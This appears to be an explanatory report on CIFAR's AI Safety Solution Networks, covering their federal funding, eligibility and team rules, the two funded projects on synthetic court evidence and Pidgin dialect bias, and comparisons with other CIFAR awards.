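# CIFAR AI Safety Solution Networks: Program Design, Call for Proposals and Funding

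## Who runs and pays for the networks, and where the format came from

A Solution Network is a team of up to six people from different disciplines whom the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) pays to design a solution to a defined problem, build it and put it into use. CIFAR is a Toronto charity that runs long-term research programs, largely on government money, and since 2017 it has led Canada's national AI research strategy. It first used the format in 2020, for AI governance in poorer countries, and then for health care. In November 2025 it launched the first two networks on AI safety. One is working on defences against AI-generated evidence in court, the other on the bias of language models against speakers of dialects, and each has $700,000 to spend over two years. (All amounts are in Canadian dollars unless stated.)

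The money for these two networks comes from the federal government, through an institute that is younger than the format.

### The Canadian AI Safety Institute and its budget

The Canadian government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) in Montréal on 12 November 2024, with $50 million it had announced that April. A United States center with the same acronym is not involved in these grants. The Canadian institute does much of its work through other organizations. An office inside Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the federal industry department, handles policy and international relations, and the research is divided into two streams.

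In one stream, researchers propose projects and CIFAR funds a selection of them. Solution Networks belong to this stream, as do Catalyst grants, which are smaller, shorter awards for single research projects. In the other stream, the government sets projects that serve its priorities, such as cybersecurity and national security, and the National Research Council, a federal research agency, leads them (Brooks, 2024, *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*). The government stream had 13 projects by the time of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Question Period Note* (2025), a briefing that helps the minister answer questions in Parliament. They include work on deepfake detection, safe robots, the risks of autonomous AI agents, and benchmarks for AI models. The note is dated September 2025 but covers the launch of the two networks in November, so the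 count is from late 2025 at the earliest.

CIFAR calls its stream the CAISI Research Program. In the federal register of grants and contributions, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada lists the agreement behind it at $27 million, running from 8 November 2024 to 31 March 2029. The $27 million is 54 percent of CAISI's original $50 million, which leaves $23 million for the National Research Council's projects, the office and the international work. The two networks together cost $1.4 million, about 5 percent of CIFAR's share. Unless the government extends the agreement or adds money, any further two-year network would have to start by about the end of March 2027 to finish before the agreement ends.

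The department expects mostly academic results from the $27 million: new knowledge, skills and infrastructure; collaboration between universities, companies and public bodies; material that policymakers can use; and trained people who stay in the field. It doesn't list a working tool in use among these results, although the program's stated purpose mentions "adoption and deployment". The requirement that a network implement something therefore seems to come more from CIFAR's format than from the terms of the federal funding.

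On 4 June 2026, the government published a new national AI strategy that committed a further $50 million to the institute. *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, 2026) allocates the money to tracking emerging risks, advancing technical research, and conducting transparent evaluations of AI models. It assigns none of this money to CIFAR. When launching the strategy, the Prime Minister of Canada (2026) described the expansion in terms of the evaluations. CIFAR does gain from the strategy, which also promises roughly 70 more Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, according to *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026). The Chairs are multi-year appointments that fund individual researchers through one of the three National AI Institutes: Amii in Edmonton, Mila in Montréal and the Vector Institute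 in Toronto.

The institute's recent activity also suggests a focus on evaluation. The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute's first blog post, in July 2026, was about what evaluators should disclose about their tests. In October the Canadian and British governments renewed their partnership on AI security, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) includes plans to explore coordinated evaluations and staff exchanges. CIFAR could still receive more money, because "technical research" could be funded through either stream. But applicants can't assume that the research program will double because the institute's funding has.

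One part of the institute's international work is closely related to the Solution Networks. With Australia, it co-leads research on synthetic content (text, images, audio or video that AI has generated or altered) for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of ten jurisdictions. The courts network deals with synthetic content in court.

### Who steers the research program

CIFAR runs the program with the help of a CAISI Research Council. Co-directors Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis chair the Council and provide scientific leadership. Papernot is a computer scientist who studies the security and privacy of machine learning, including how to remove data from a trained system. Régis is a legal scholar who works on AI regulation in health care, human rights and global governance. CIFAR asks the networks for a similar pairing of a technical researcher with someone from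 law or policy.

The full membership, as CIFAR announced it in February 2025, was:

| Member | Affiliation |
|---|---|
| Nicolas Papernot (co-director) | Vector Institute; University of Toronto |
| Catherine Régis (co-director) | Mila; Université de Montréal |
| Mathias Lécuyer | University of British Columbia |
| Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac | Amii |
| Joel Martin | National Research Council |
| Sheila McIlraith | Vector Institute; University of Toronto |
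| Deval Pandya | Vector Institute |
| Benjamin Prud'homme | Mila |
| Reihaneh Rabbany | Mila; McGill University |
| Geoffrey Rockwell | Amii; University of Alberta |
| Elissa Strome | CIFAR |

CIFAR's announcements leave it a little unclear how much power the Council has. Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*, described its role as advisory. Two months earlier, Brooks (2024), in *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program*, wrote that it would meet monthly "to set priorities and make funding decisions", including decisions about Solution Networks. Applicants should probably assume that the Council's view matters a lot.

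Eight of the council's eleven members hold positions at one of the three National AI Institutes, and five of those eight are AI Chairs. Researchers at the same institutes are likely to apply for the program's funding. It would be hard to staff an expert council in Canada without this overlap, and CIFAR opened three seats to anyone active in Canadian AI with expertise in safety, whatever their discipline. But conflict-of-interest rules matter more than usual in a community this small.

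In a webinar in early 2025, the co-directors also said that the program would start with known and emerging risks and leave aside, for the time being, the possibility that a far more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. They excluded research on AI's environmental effects altogether, according to Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. CIFAR's formal aims for the program are broader and include both the short-term and the long-term risks of frontier systems. Fake evidence and dialect bias both fit the co-directors' narrower starting priorities, but work on the loss of human control over AI would fit only the formal aims.

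### The first network: AI governance for women farmers in India

CIFAR developed the format well before it had a safety program. In September 2020 it issued a call with the International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a Canadian public body that funds research in developing countries. They offered to support one team for three years to "design, develop and implement a novel AI governance solution" in a low- or middle-income country. According to *CIFAR & IDRC announce global call for AI governance solutions* (Davidson, 2020), the team needed at least six experts from several countries and sectors, including at least one from Canada and at least one from the place where the team would apply its solution. Six later became the maximum team size.

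The winning team, Data Communities for Inclusion, worked with a federation of cooperatives that belongs to India's Self-Employed Women's Association. Its co-directors were Colin Clark, an inclusive-design specialist at OCAD University in Canada, and Revathi Kollegala, the federation's technology advisor. Women farmers depended on middlemen because they lacked the market information and technology to sell directly. *Global research network to boost economic opportunities for women agricultural workers* (Davidson, 2021) describes two products the team planned. The first was an open-source data platform that would track supply and demand for the farmers' produce, estimate production costs and predict prices. The second was a toolkit that would let other communities reuse the methods.

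*Data Communities for Inclusion* (Sandusky, 2024) reports that, after three years of funding, the network had a toolkit on a public website, with guides and case studies on how cooperatives can govern data and AI. One resource is a report on how two farmer cooperatives used local support centres and WhatsApp to keep members informed during the COVID-19 pandemic. The network had also moved to what CIFAR calls a self-sustaining model. The article does not report a working market-data platform or mention price predictions. An article by the funder about its first network would probably have mentioned a platform that farmers were using, so the team most likely changed course or never finished it. The team's demonstrated output is guidance, which is useful but much easier to produce than a price-forecasting service.

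### The health networks

The second call, in 2022, was about AI in Canadian health care and aimed to get models that worked in studies into use in hospitals. Most of the program's current rules date from this call. According to a University of Guelph funding notice, each team was to have two co-directors and up to four other members, all affiliated with Canadian organizations. The team had to include a computer or data scientist, an expert in law, ethics or policy, and someone based where the team would implement its solution. CIFAR would not consider proposals whose main goal was to advance a field of study, or that offered only a technical improvement such as a better algorithm.

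CIFAR chose two of the dozens of proposals it received, each with more than $900,000 in funding over three years (Sandusky, 2023, *CIFAR announces launch of two AI for Health Solution Networks*). IVADO, a research consortium based at the Université de Montréal, shared the cost of one of them.

Integrated AI for Health Imaging has the best-documented results of any Solution Network so far. Hospitals keep their scans in a picture archiving and communication system, or PACS, which is hard to connect to AI models. The team's software, PACS-AI, lets a model read a scan from the archive and return its result while the doctor is working. *Novel Networks* (Davidson, 2025) describes a study of more than 200 patients in Montréal, San Francisco and Ottawa, in which the researchers ran an algorithm called CathEF through PACS-AI to detect heart failure in people who had had a heart attack. CathEF gave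 its predictions in under five seconds and reliably identified the underlying heart damage. The team also described the platform in the *Canadian Journal of Cardiology* in June 2024, according to CIFAR's *Integrated AI for Health Imaging*.

The study is evidence that the software works, but the network's purpose was to get it adopted, and its spread has been less impressive. Sandusky reported in 2023, before the network's work began, that PACS-AI was already in three Canadian hospitals. Davidson's article two years later also lists three: the Montreal Heart Institute, the Université de Montréal's hospital centre and the Ottawa Heart Institute, all using it as a research tool. Robert Avram, a co-director, had hoped that within three years PACS-AI would become the "cornerstone" for bringing AI models into Canadian health care.

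The other team, AI for Diabetes Prediction & Prevention, works in Peel Region, a large and diverse area of Ontario with a high rate of diabetes. It also began with working models, which use routine health records to predict diabetes up to five years before a diagnosis. Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Transforming diabetes care* shows that the researchers had validated these models before CIFAR's funding arrived. The team planned to work out with local health officials how to use the models responsibly, then give those officials a dashboard that shows where prevention is most needed. Deployment, monitoring and evaluation were planned for the third year. By 2025 the team hoped for implementation by fall 2026, which is after the three years end if they are counted from the July 2023 announcement. The latest activity in CIFAR's *AI for Diabetes Prediction & Prevention* is a team meeting in November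 2025.

### What CIFAR kept and what it changed for AI safety

CIFAR kept the core rules of its health networks for the AI safety networks: up to six people, two co-directors, a mix of technical and legal or social expertise, and a final product that people use. The theme is new, and so is the funding source, since the first network was funded through the national AI research strategy. CIFAR also cut the term from three years to two. The total funding is lower than for the health networks, but the yearly rate is slightly higher, at $350,000 compared with a little over $300,000. CIFAR's general Solution Networks page still lists the three-year term.

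Judging by the earlier networks, the shorter term is the most worrying of these changes. Both health teams started with a working product, but about two years in, one had its software in hospitals only for research and the other was still preparing to deploy. The team in India started with a plan and had produced a toolkit by the end. Three networks are a very small sample, and hospitals are slow to adopt new tools. Even so, an AI safety team that starts without a prototype would have to move faster than any of these teams to get a tool into regular use before its funding ends.

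## How to qualify: the 2025 call, the team rules and the selection

A team with a prototype also had an advantage when applying, because CIFAR left little time to prepare. It announced the call on 4 March 2025 and closed it six weeks later, on 15 April. In that time applicants had to agree on a product, recruit up to six people from different fields and write an expression of interest, a short first application that funders use to choose who may submit a full proposal. CIFAR announced the two winning teams on 19 November 2025, about seven months after the deadline.

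Researchers at some universities probably had closer to four weeks than the full six to apply, because universities often require internal approval before researchers submit anything to a funder. Memorial University's *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR*, an entry in its funding tracker, lists an internal deadline for humanities and social sciences researchers two weeks before CIFAR's.

### Was there a second call in 2026?

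Most of what follows relies on the same entry, which summarizes the call's rules in some detail. But Memorial files the call under 2026 and gives CIFAR's deadline as 21 April 2026, marked "confirmed". If that date is right, CIFAR ran a second call a year after the first.

There is little sign of another call from CIFAR. In June 2026 its Solution Networks page listed only the March 2025 call. This is weak evidence, because the page's latest update was from November 2025 and CIFAR may have stopped updating it.

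CIFAR's news from the spring of 2026 is stronger evidence about whether there was a second call. If a second call had also run for six weeks, it would have opened around 10 March. On 28 March, Davidson (2026), in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety*, announced eight new Catalyst projects but did not mention an open call for Solution Networks. That omission would be odd if a call were open, because the article is for the researchers who might apply. Granted AI, a grant-listing website, has a copy of CIFAR's program page that includes the 28 March news and still describes the Solution Networks call as closed.

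Someone at Memorial most likely reused the 2025 entry and estimated the new deadline from the old one, since 15 April 2025 and 21 April 2026 are both the third Tuesday of the month. But CIFAR could also have chosen the third Tuesday in both years, and it is hard to see why an estimated deadline would be labelled "confirmed". On the 2025 timetable, a second call would have led to awards around late November 2026, so the launch of a new network in the following months would be good evidence that CIFAR held one.

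The uncertainty matters less for the rules, because the text of Memorial's entry almost certainly comes from the 2025 call or a later call that copied it. The two streams it lists closely match the two funded networks. The number of awards is the detail most likely to differ. Memorial's entry gives a maximum of three networks, and CIFAR funded two. If that maximum applied in 2025, CIFAR funded one fewer than it could have, and it didn't explain why in its award announcement.

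### Does the project fit?

A project had to fit one of two streams. Stream A was for reducing the safety risks of synthetic content, which is a government priority. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), a call for the smaller grants, lists it among five priority research areas for the Canadian AI Safety Institute. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada and its Australian counterpart have also published a joint *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*.

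Stream B was open to any AI safety topic in the Global South, a loose term for the poorer countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Pacific. It resembles the 2020 call for low- and middle-income countries. IDRC, CIFAR's partner in that call, co-funds the dialect network.

The streams left large gaps. AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend, is another of the institute's five priorities, but a Canadian team with a tool for keeping autonomous agents under human control could not enter any stream unless it planned to apply the tool in the Global South.

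Within either stream, the team had to develop "defined prototypes, practices, and tools", and these could be technical or concern governance. A procedure for court clerks could therefore qualify as well as a piece of software. CIFAR refused to consider a proposal if any of the following applied:

- It did not focus on mitigating the safety risks of advanced AI systems at scale.
- Its primary goal was new knowledge or understanding that would advance a field of study.
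- It was solely technical, for example a plan to improve a machine learning algorithm.

Only the condition about advanced AI is new since the 2022 health call. Both health networks would probably fail it, because helping doctors and health officials use predictive models doesn't protect people from the risks of advanced AI.

The wording of the exclusions still allowed a team to do original research if it served a product, and to spend much of its effort on engineering if it also dealt with how people would use the result. For example, the dialect network plans to create the first bias and safety benchmarks for Nigerian Pidgin English. A benchmark on its own looks much like a research contribution, but the team plans to make it part of a toolkit for checking and correcting language models, which probably helped the proposal qualify.

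It is less clear how "advanced" the AI has to be. CIFAR's Catalyst call describes advanced systems as "leading-edge frontier models", and Memorial's summary of the Solution Networks call uses "leading-edge" too. On a strict reading, the dialect network is a borderline case, because language models don't need frontier capabilities to mistake Pidgin for toxic speech, and older and weaker models probably do it too. The mistake can still harm many people, since more than 140 million speak Pidgin. CIFAR funded the project, so it seems to accept ordinary failures of widely used models as safety risks.

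The courts team had an easier case to make. In *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025), co-director Ebrahim Bagheri says that forging evidence used to take a lot of time and money, but with AI people can now do it "at scale and at convenience".

Two hypothetical projects on the same problem illustrate where the line probably falls. Fraudsters can use AI to clone a person's voice, then phone an older relative and ask for money.

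In an invented example of a project that would qualify, a team develops a phone app that warns people during a call when the voice is probably synthetic. The team also writes a procedure for credit unions to delay a large transfer after such a warning, and two credit unions agree to try both. The project fits Stream A. The risk comes from recent voice generators, which let a fraudster target thousands of families cheaply. The app is a defined tool and the procedure is a defined practice. A legal scholar on the team works out when a credit union may hold back a customer's money. The team might well publish papers on voice detection, but the project could succeed without them.

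**An invented project that would probably fail.** Another team wants to train a detector that beats the best published accuracy on a standard set of cloned voices, then publish the method and release the code. The topic fits the call, and the team with the app might use the result. CIFAR would still probably reject the proposal as solely technical, because it ends with a better algorithm and has no plan for anyone to use it. Adding a law professor wouldn't help unless the work itself changed.

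### Who has to be on the team

Every team needed two co-directors and could have up to four other members. CIFAR doesn't explain these rules, but most of the reasons are easy to guess. Two leaders can cover two disciplines, and the project can continue if one of them leaves. A limit of six people keeps the cost down, since CIFAR pays each member a stipend.

At least one team member had to hold a faculty or staff position at Amii, Mila or the Vector Institute. In the health call, CIFAR had only encouraged teams to include an AI Chair. The stricter rule guarantees some contact with the country's main AI research centres and ties the networks to the national AI strategy. It also means that teams with plenty of expertise but no colleague at an institute must recruit one quickly or be excluded.

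Members could come from universities, government or industry. CIFAR wanted them for their expertise, "not as representatives of an organization", and would not pay stipends to those from government or industry, presumably because their employers already pay them. Because members don't represent their employers, a civil servant can give frank advice without speaking for a ministry. But a court administrator could also join a network without committing the court to use anything the network made. For a program that wants its products used, that commitment may matter more than the advice.

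Teams also had to consider equity, diversity and inclusion, including gender representation, in choosing their members. Memorial's summary has no quota or minimum.

The remaining rules depended on the stream. A Stream A team needed at least one member with expertise in the social sciences, humanities or law and at least one with technical expertise in AI, which fits CIFAR's refusal to fund purely technical work. The team could include people from abroad, but most members had to be in Canada, so a full team of six needed at least four there. This is probably because the money is federal and the program is supposed to build up Canadian research.

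For Stream B, CIFAR required each team to have at least one member in Canada and at least one in the part of the Global South where the team would apply its solution. A local member can notice early that a tool won't work there. CIFAR also preferred teams with members from at least two countries in the Global South, probably because it hoped the product would be useful in more than one place.

The only disciplinary requirement Memorial lists for Stream B is that the team be multidisciplinary. But CIFAR's standing rules for all Solution Networks require a computer or data scientist and an expert in the legal, ethical or policy implications of AI, so a cautious Stream B applicant would include both.

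### Checking the two funded teams

The table lists all twelve members, the affiliations Brooks gives for them, and the requirements each helps the team meet. For the technical requirement, it also uses the University of Waterloo's *Computer science professors receive CIFAR grants for AI safety* (2025), which identifies Maura R. Grossman, Yuntian Deng and Wenhu Chen as computer science professors.

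| Member | Affiliation | Helps to meet |
|---|---|---|
| **Courts network (Stream A)** | | |
| Ebrahim Bagheri (co-director) | University of Toronto | Technical expertise; Canadian majority |
| Maura R. Grossman (co-director) | University of Waterloo; Osgoode Hall Law School; Vector Institute | Institute link; legal and technical expertise; Canadian majority |
| Karen Eltis | University of Ottawa | Canadian majority |
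| Jacquelyn Burkell | Western University | Canadian majority |
| Vered Shwartz | University of British Columbia; Vector Institute | Institute link; Canadian majority |
| Yuntian Deng | University of Waterloo | Technical expertise; Canadian majority |
| **Dialect network (Stream B)** | | |
| Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari (co-director) | York University; Vector Institute | Institute link; member in Canada |
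| Blessing Ogbuokiri (co-director) | Brock University | Member in Canada |
| Wenhu Chen | University of Waterloo; Vector Institute | Institute link; technical expertise; member in Canada |
| Collins Nnalue Udanor | University of Nigeria | Member in the Global South |
| Thomas-Michael Emeka Chukwumezie | University of Nigeria | Member in the Global South |
| Deborah Damilola Adeyemo | University of Ibadan | Member in the Global South |

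The courts team more than meets every Stream A rule that an outsider can check. All six members work in Canada, two have positions at Vector, and Grossman alone covers both law and computer science.

The dialect team meets the firm requirements for Stream B but not the preference for two countries, since its three members in the Global South all work in Nigeria. People also speak Pidgin elsewhere in West Africa, so a second country would have made sense. CIFAR evidently thought other strengths could outweigh this preference. It is less clear whether the team satisfies CIFAR's standing rule about a legal, ethical or policy expert, because the announcement mentions a policymaking objective but doesn't give the members' disciplines.

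All twelve core members of the two teams are academics, although CIFAR also welcomed people from government and industry. The lack of a stipend may have put some people off, and six weeks is a short time to persuade a court or a company to release someone.

This is a bigger concern for the courts network. CIFAR's standing rules, which it also applied to the health networks, require at least one member from the setting where the team will implement its solution. Stream B keeps a version of this rule by requiring a local member. Memorial's summary has no equivalent for Stream A, and nobody on the courts team is listed as holding a position in a court. Academics can consult judges and clerks, and some may have worked with them for years. But the health networks had people inside the health system and still found adoption slow, so it is strange to drop the rule for a team with less time.

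### How CIFAR chose

CIFAR has published much less about the selection than about eligibility. In its award announcement, CIFAR doesn't say how many teams applied, who assessed them or what criteria the assessors used, and Memorial's summary has no criteria either. So applicants can't work out a success rate, or tell whether CIFAR gave more weight to the team, the idea or the chances of adoption.

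The Research Council was probably involved in the selection, but how much say it had is unclear. For the Catalyst grants, the council and external experts score proposals against weighted criteria. CIFAR may have done something similar for the networks, but basing a Solution Network proposal on the Catalyst weights would be a mistake.

The number of stages is also uncertain. A call for expressions of interest normally leads to at least one more round. The 2022 health call had three steps, according to Memorial University's *Second Call for EOI’s*:

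1. Teams submitted expressions of interest by 21 November 2022, and CIFAR told the successful ones by 19 December.
2. Those teams had until 20 February 2023 to write full proposals.
3. CIFAR notified the finalists by 11 April, and they presented their proposals to an online review panel in May.

CIFAR announced those winners in July 2023, about eight months after the first deadline. The seven months in 2025 would have been enough for a similar process, but that doesn't prove CIFAR used one. In the health call, CIFAR did not share the criteria for full proposals until it had invited teams to write them. If it did the same in 2025, applicants had only the eligibility rules and exclusions to guide their expressions of interest.

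CIFAR's program pages, the Catalyst call and Memorial's summary of the Solution Networks call don't include a conflict-of-interest rule. CIFAR may well have an internal one, as research funders usually do. A published rule would be especially useful because every team must have a member at one of the three institutes where most of the council works.

Both winning teams meet the institute requirement through Vector, where three of the council members work. This could easily be chance, since two winning teams would share an institute one time in three if each institute were equally likely to provide the link. There is no sign in the public record that anyone favoured a colleague.

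An ordinary recusal rule, requiring council members to step aside whenever an applicant came from their own institute or university, would have been workable. For the courts network, Nicolas Papernot, Sheila McIlraith and Deval Pandya would have stepped aside because of their Vector affiliation, and Mathias Lécuyer because Shwartz also works at the University of British Columbia. Seven members would have remained to decide on that network, and eight on the dialect network.

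A council member who recuses themselves from judging a colleague's proposal can still vote against its rivals. External reviewers with no link to any of the institutes would help with that. CIFAR could also publish the assessors' names and the recusal rule after each round with very little effort.

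## What a network receives, compared with Catalyst grants and AI Chairs

Each of the two winning teams has $350,000 a year to spend. CIFAR's award announcement has no budget breakdown, so the best guide to how a team divides the money is the general formula for Solution Networks. CIFAR offers $60,000 a year to each co-director, $25,000 a year to each other member, and up to $60,000 a year for costs "directly associated with advancing the network's solution". For a full team of six, that comes to:

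| | One year | Two years | Three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two co-directors | $120,000 | $240,000 | $360,000 |
| Four other members | $100,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Shared costs (maximum) | $60,000 | $120,000 | $180,000 |
| **Total** | **$280,000** | **$560,000** | **$840,000** |

The AI safety networks each get $700,000 for two years, which is $140,000 more than the formula gives. CIFAR doesn't explain the difference in its announcement or on its program page.

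Part of the $140,000 probably pays for meetings, which CIFAR promises in addition to the formula without naming a sum. The health networks each received more than $900,000 over three years, at least $60,000 above the formula, or $20,000 a year. If that gap paid for meetings, and the safety networks' meetings cost a similar amount each year, about $100,000 is still unexplained. CIFAR may have raised the individual rates, added money for computing, or just picked a round number. IDRC's contribution can't be the reason, because the courts network gets the same $700,000 without it.

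### What the money can pay for

In its notice for the health call, the University of Guelph described the payments to members as support for research and development related to the network. Memorial University calls them stipends, which sounds like personal income, but a professor would probably spend the $25,000 on a student or research assistant.

Under the formula, individual members control $220,000 of the $280,000 a year, and the team has at most $60,000 for shared costs. That is a small budget for putting a tool into use. It might pay for one junior developer, with little left for hosting the software or testing it with users. If the whole extra $140,000 went to shared costs, the team would have a much more realistic $130,000 a year for them. Otherwise the members would have to pool their individual money, and it isn't clear whether CIFAR expects them to.

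The meeting support covers at least two interactions a year between the members and outside experts, in person or online. The health networks have met at roughly that pace. By May 2025, less than two years after CIFAR announced them, the imaging team had met four times and the diabetes team three. Travel money matters a lot for the dialect network, which has members in Canada and Nigeria. The courts network could invite judges and clerks to its meetings, which would partly make up for the team having no members from a court.

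The rule against stipends for government and industry members could also reduce a team's budget. If CIFAR applies the formula strictly, a team loses $25,000 a year for each such member, or $60,000 for a co-director. CIFAR might instead let the team spend the money on shared costs. The rule mentions only government and industry, so someone from a legal clinic or another charity could presumably receive a stipend. The rule did not reduce the two funded teams' budgets, since all their members are academics.

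### How much does IDRC pay?

CIFAR's *Mitigating Dialect Bias* lists IDRC and CIFAR as the dialect network's supporters but doesn't give each one's share of the funding. It is also unclear whether IDRC's money is part of the $700,000 or in addition to it.

Brock University's *Research tackles AI bias against Pidgin English* (2025) describes IDRC's money as "additional funding", which suggests that it comes on top of the $700,000. Co-director Blessing Ogbuokiri works at Brock, so the university should know, although a press office might use the word loosely. But if the team had more than $700,000 in total, CIFAR would have had good reason to announce the larger figure. CIFAR had also described the funding of both health networks in the same terms, even though IVADO shared the cost of one. IDRC's money therefore seems slightly more likely to be part of the $700,000, but only the funders can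 confirm this.

### Catalyst grants

The first AI safety Catalyst Grants went to ten projects (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*). Each received $100,000 for one year and support for up to two postdoctoral researchers. The projects range from new ways of finding weaknesses in language models to a safety system for automated chemistry labs, with a recording device modelled on an aircraft's black box. The $100,000 is nearly twice the average CIFAR Catalyst award in 2024–25, when CIFAR made 73 awards across all its programs, worth a total of $3.8 million, or about $52,000 each.

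All ten projects in the first AI safety cohort include at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair. One recipient, Sheila McIlraith, who works on AI agents, was already a member of the program's Research Council. There is no sign that she influenced her own award, but CIFAR doesn't say who assessed that round or whether council members recused themselves.

Each project in the second cohort needed a lead investigator from the social sciences or humanities who held a faculty position at a Canadian university, but a link to one of the three AI institutes was not required. CIFAR offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years and expected to fund no more than six projects. It funded eight, for a total that Davidson put at over $1 million. The average was more than $125,000 out of a possible $140,000, so most teams must have received close to the maximum.

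Potential societal impact counted for 35 percent of each proposal's score, and originality and significance for 25 percent. The applicants' research excellence and the project's feasibility counted for 15 percent each, and the team's mix of disciplines for 10 percent.

The money can pay for salaries, students, equipment and travel, and for developing policies, tools or prototypes. Teams can spend at most 20 percent of it on computing, which is $28,000 of a full award. They must report after the first year and again within 45 days of the project's end, and present their findings to the Research Council. CIFAR expected them at the program's annual meeting in fall 2026 and offered to cover their travel. Memorial's summary of the networks call has no comparable rules on spending or reporting, though the full call may have included some.

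### The Alignment Project

The research program also funds Canadian work through the Alignment Project, an international fund led by the UK government's AI Security Institute. When the call opened in 2025, CIFAR put the fund at more than £15 million, with up to £1 million per project and up to £5 million in cloud computing credits from Amazon Web Services. Canada's contribution through CIFAR was up to $1 million.

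*CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) announces four Canadian projects, each with $165,000 for one year and the possibility of a second. That is roughly a tenth of the fund's maximum, though the teams also get computing resources and expert support. One project uses statistical methods to estimate the risk of failures so rare that ordinary testing would never find them. Another uses simulated physics data to study how AI models learn. Neither would qualify for a Solution Network, because the main product of each is knowledge.

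The four projects cost $660,000 in their first year. The remaining $340,000 of a $1 million commitment would fund only two of them for a second year at the same rate, so CIFAR would need more money to extend all four.

### AI Chairs

Unlike the other awards, an AI Chair isn't tied to a single project. CIFAR says the program aims to recruit leading AI researchers to Canada and keep those already there. Each Chair receives five years of dedicated funding for research and for training students (Brooks, 2025, *CIFAR welcomes new and renewed Canada CIFAR AI Chairs*). The money comes from the national AI strategy, so the Chairs don't compete with the networks for the $27 million.

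There were 143 Chairs in May 2026. CIFAR appointed or renewed 42 of them that month with $24 million (Davidson, 2026, *Government of Canada and CIFAR announce $24M investment in top AI Talent*). CIFAR doesn't give a sum per Chair, and individual amounts may differ a lot, but the average is about $571,000, or $114,000 a year over five years. On this estimate, a Chair receives nearly twice as much each year as the formula gives a network co-director, for more than twice as long.

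The $24 million was the last of a $162.2 million budget, according to Hemmadi's (2026) *Canada's AI research program names final batch of professors*. Two weeks later, the federal government promised to expand the program. University Affairs' *New federal AI strategy emphasizes university research, training and commercialization* gives a target of nearly 200 Chairs. The exact number of new positions is uncertain, because that target would add fewer than 60 Chairs and other reports put the increase at about 70.

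The table compares the five kinds of award. The yearly figure for AI Chairs is the estimate above.

| Award | Purpose | Recipient | Money | Length | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution Network | Build a solution and put it into use | Team of up to six | $350,000 a year | Two years | A member at an AI institute; no stipends for government or industry members |
| Catalyst grant, first cohort | AI safety research and postdoctoral training | Ten projects | $100,000 | One year | Support for up to two postdoctoral researchers |
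| Catalyst grant, second cohort | Research on the social side of AI safety | Eight projects led by social scientists or humanists | Up to $70,000 a year | Up to two years | 20 percent limit on computing; reports and presentations |
| Alignment Project | AI alignment research | Four Canadian projects | $165,000 | One year, perhaps two | Selection through the UK-led call |
| AI Chair | Recruit and keep AI researchers | 143 individuals | About $114,000 a year on average | Five years, renewable | Affiliation with an AI institute |

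### Which award suits whom?

A Solution Network suits a team that already has a prototype and knows who will use it.

The second Catalyst call was a better fit for a legal scholar or sociologist with a research question. It required one or two lead investigators instead of a large team, and CIFAR offered to help them find collaborators in other disciplines. A computer scientist couldn't lead one of those projects without expertise in the social sciences or humanities, though eligibility for the next call may depend on its theme. The Alignment Project best suits technical alignment research, especially if it needs a lot of computing.

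An AI Chair makes most sense for a researcher who wants to build a lab over several years. The institutes seem to nominate candidates, since every Chair must belong to one and CIFAR's 2026 list describes Vector's two new names as "nominations". Postdoctoral researchers can't lead a project under the second Catalyst call, but they can look for a position on a funded project.

One person can hold several of these awards. Ebrahim Bagheri, who co-directs the courts network, also shares a first-cohort Catalyst grant to protect knowledge graphs (the databases of linked facts behind many search tools) from false information. The one-year grant began around June 2025, so it probably overlapped with the start of the network. Vered Shwartz and Wenhu Chen are AI Chairs as well as network members. Zhijing Jin, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, is an AI Chair who also has an Alignment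 Project award and is part of a second-cohort Catalyst project.

CIFAR has good reasons to allow this, since Canada has few AI safety researchers and a Chair's long-term funding can keep a lab going between short grants. But the same people then have to divide their time. A two-year network may be shorter of its co-directors' time than of money, so CIFAR should ask applicants how many hours they can commit.

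### Where the program's money has gone

*A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reports that the program awarded $2.4 million to 12 projects in 2025. Ten Catalyst grants of $100,000 each account for $1 million, and two networks at $700,000 each account for the other $1.4 million. The networks therefore received 58 percent of the money awarded that year, and about 5 percent of the $27 million in federal money.

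Both percentages assume that the program paid the full $1.4 million. They are too high if the dialect network's $700,000 includes IDRC's money. For example, if IDRC paid half of that $700,000, the program would have spent $1.05 million on networks, which is 51 percent of its own spending on the 12 projects and just under 4 percent of the $27 million. If IDRC's money is in addition to the $700,000, the percentages are right, and the dialect network has a larger budget than the courts network.

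The networks' share has fallen since then. By the end of March 2026, the program had announced just over $4 million for 24 projects, including the first year of the Alignment Project awards and the second Catalyst cohort. The networks account for about a third of that money.

The $4 million is about 15 percent of the $27 million, although almost a third of the agreement's term had passed. There may be room for more networks, but probably less than these figures suggest, because the program also has to pay for staff and meetings. It may be supporting the institutes' own work too, since Davidson's review highlights a Mila project on the risks of companion chatbots and a Vector study of 11 AI models, neither of which is among the 12 projects.

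### Two large awards or fourteen small ones?

For the price of the two networks, CIFAR could have funded 14 more first-cohort Catalyst grants, supporting up to 28 postdoctoral researchers. Most research projects don't turn out as planned, and nobody can reliably pick the best ones in advance, which is a good reason to fund many. Small grants also bring more people into a young field.

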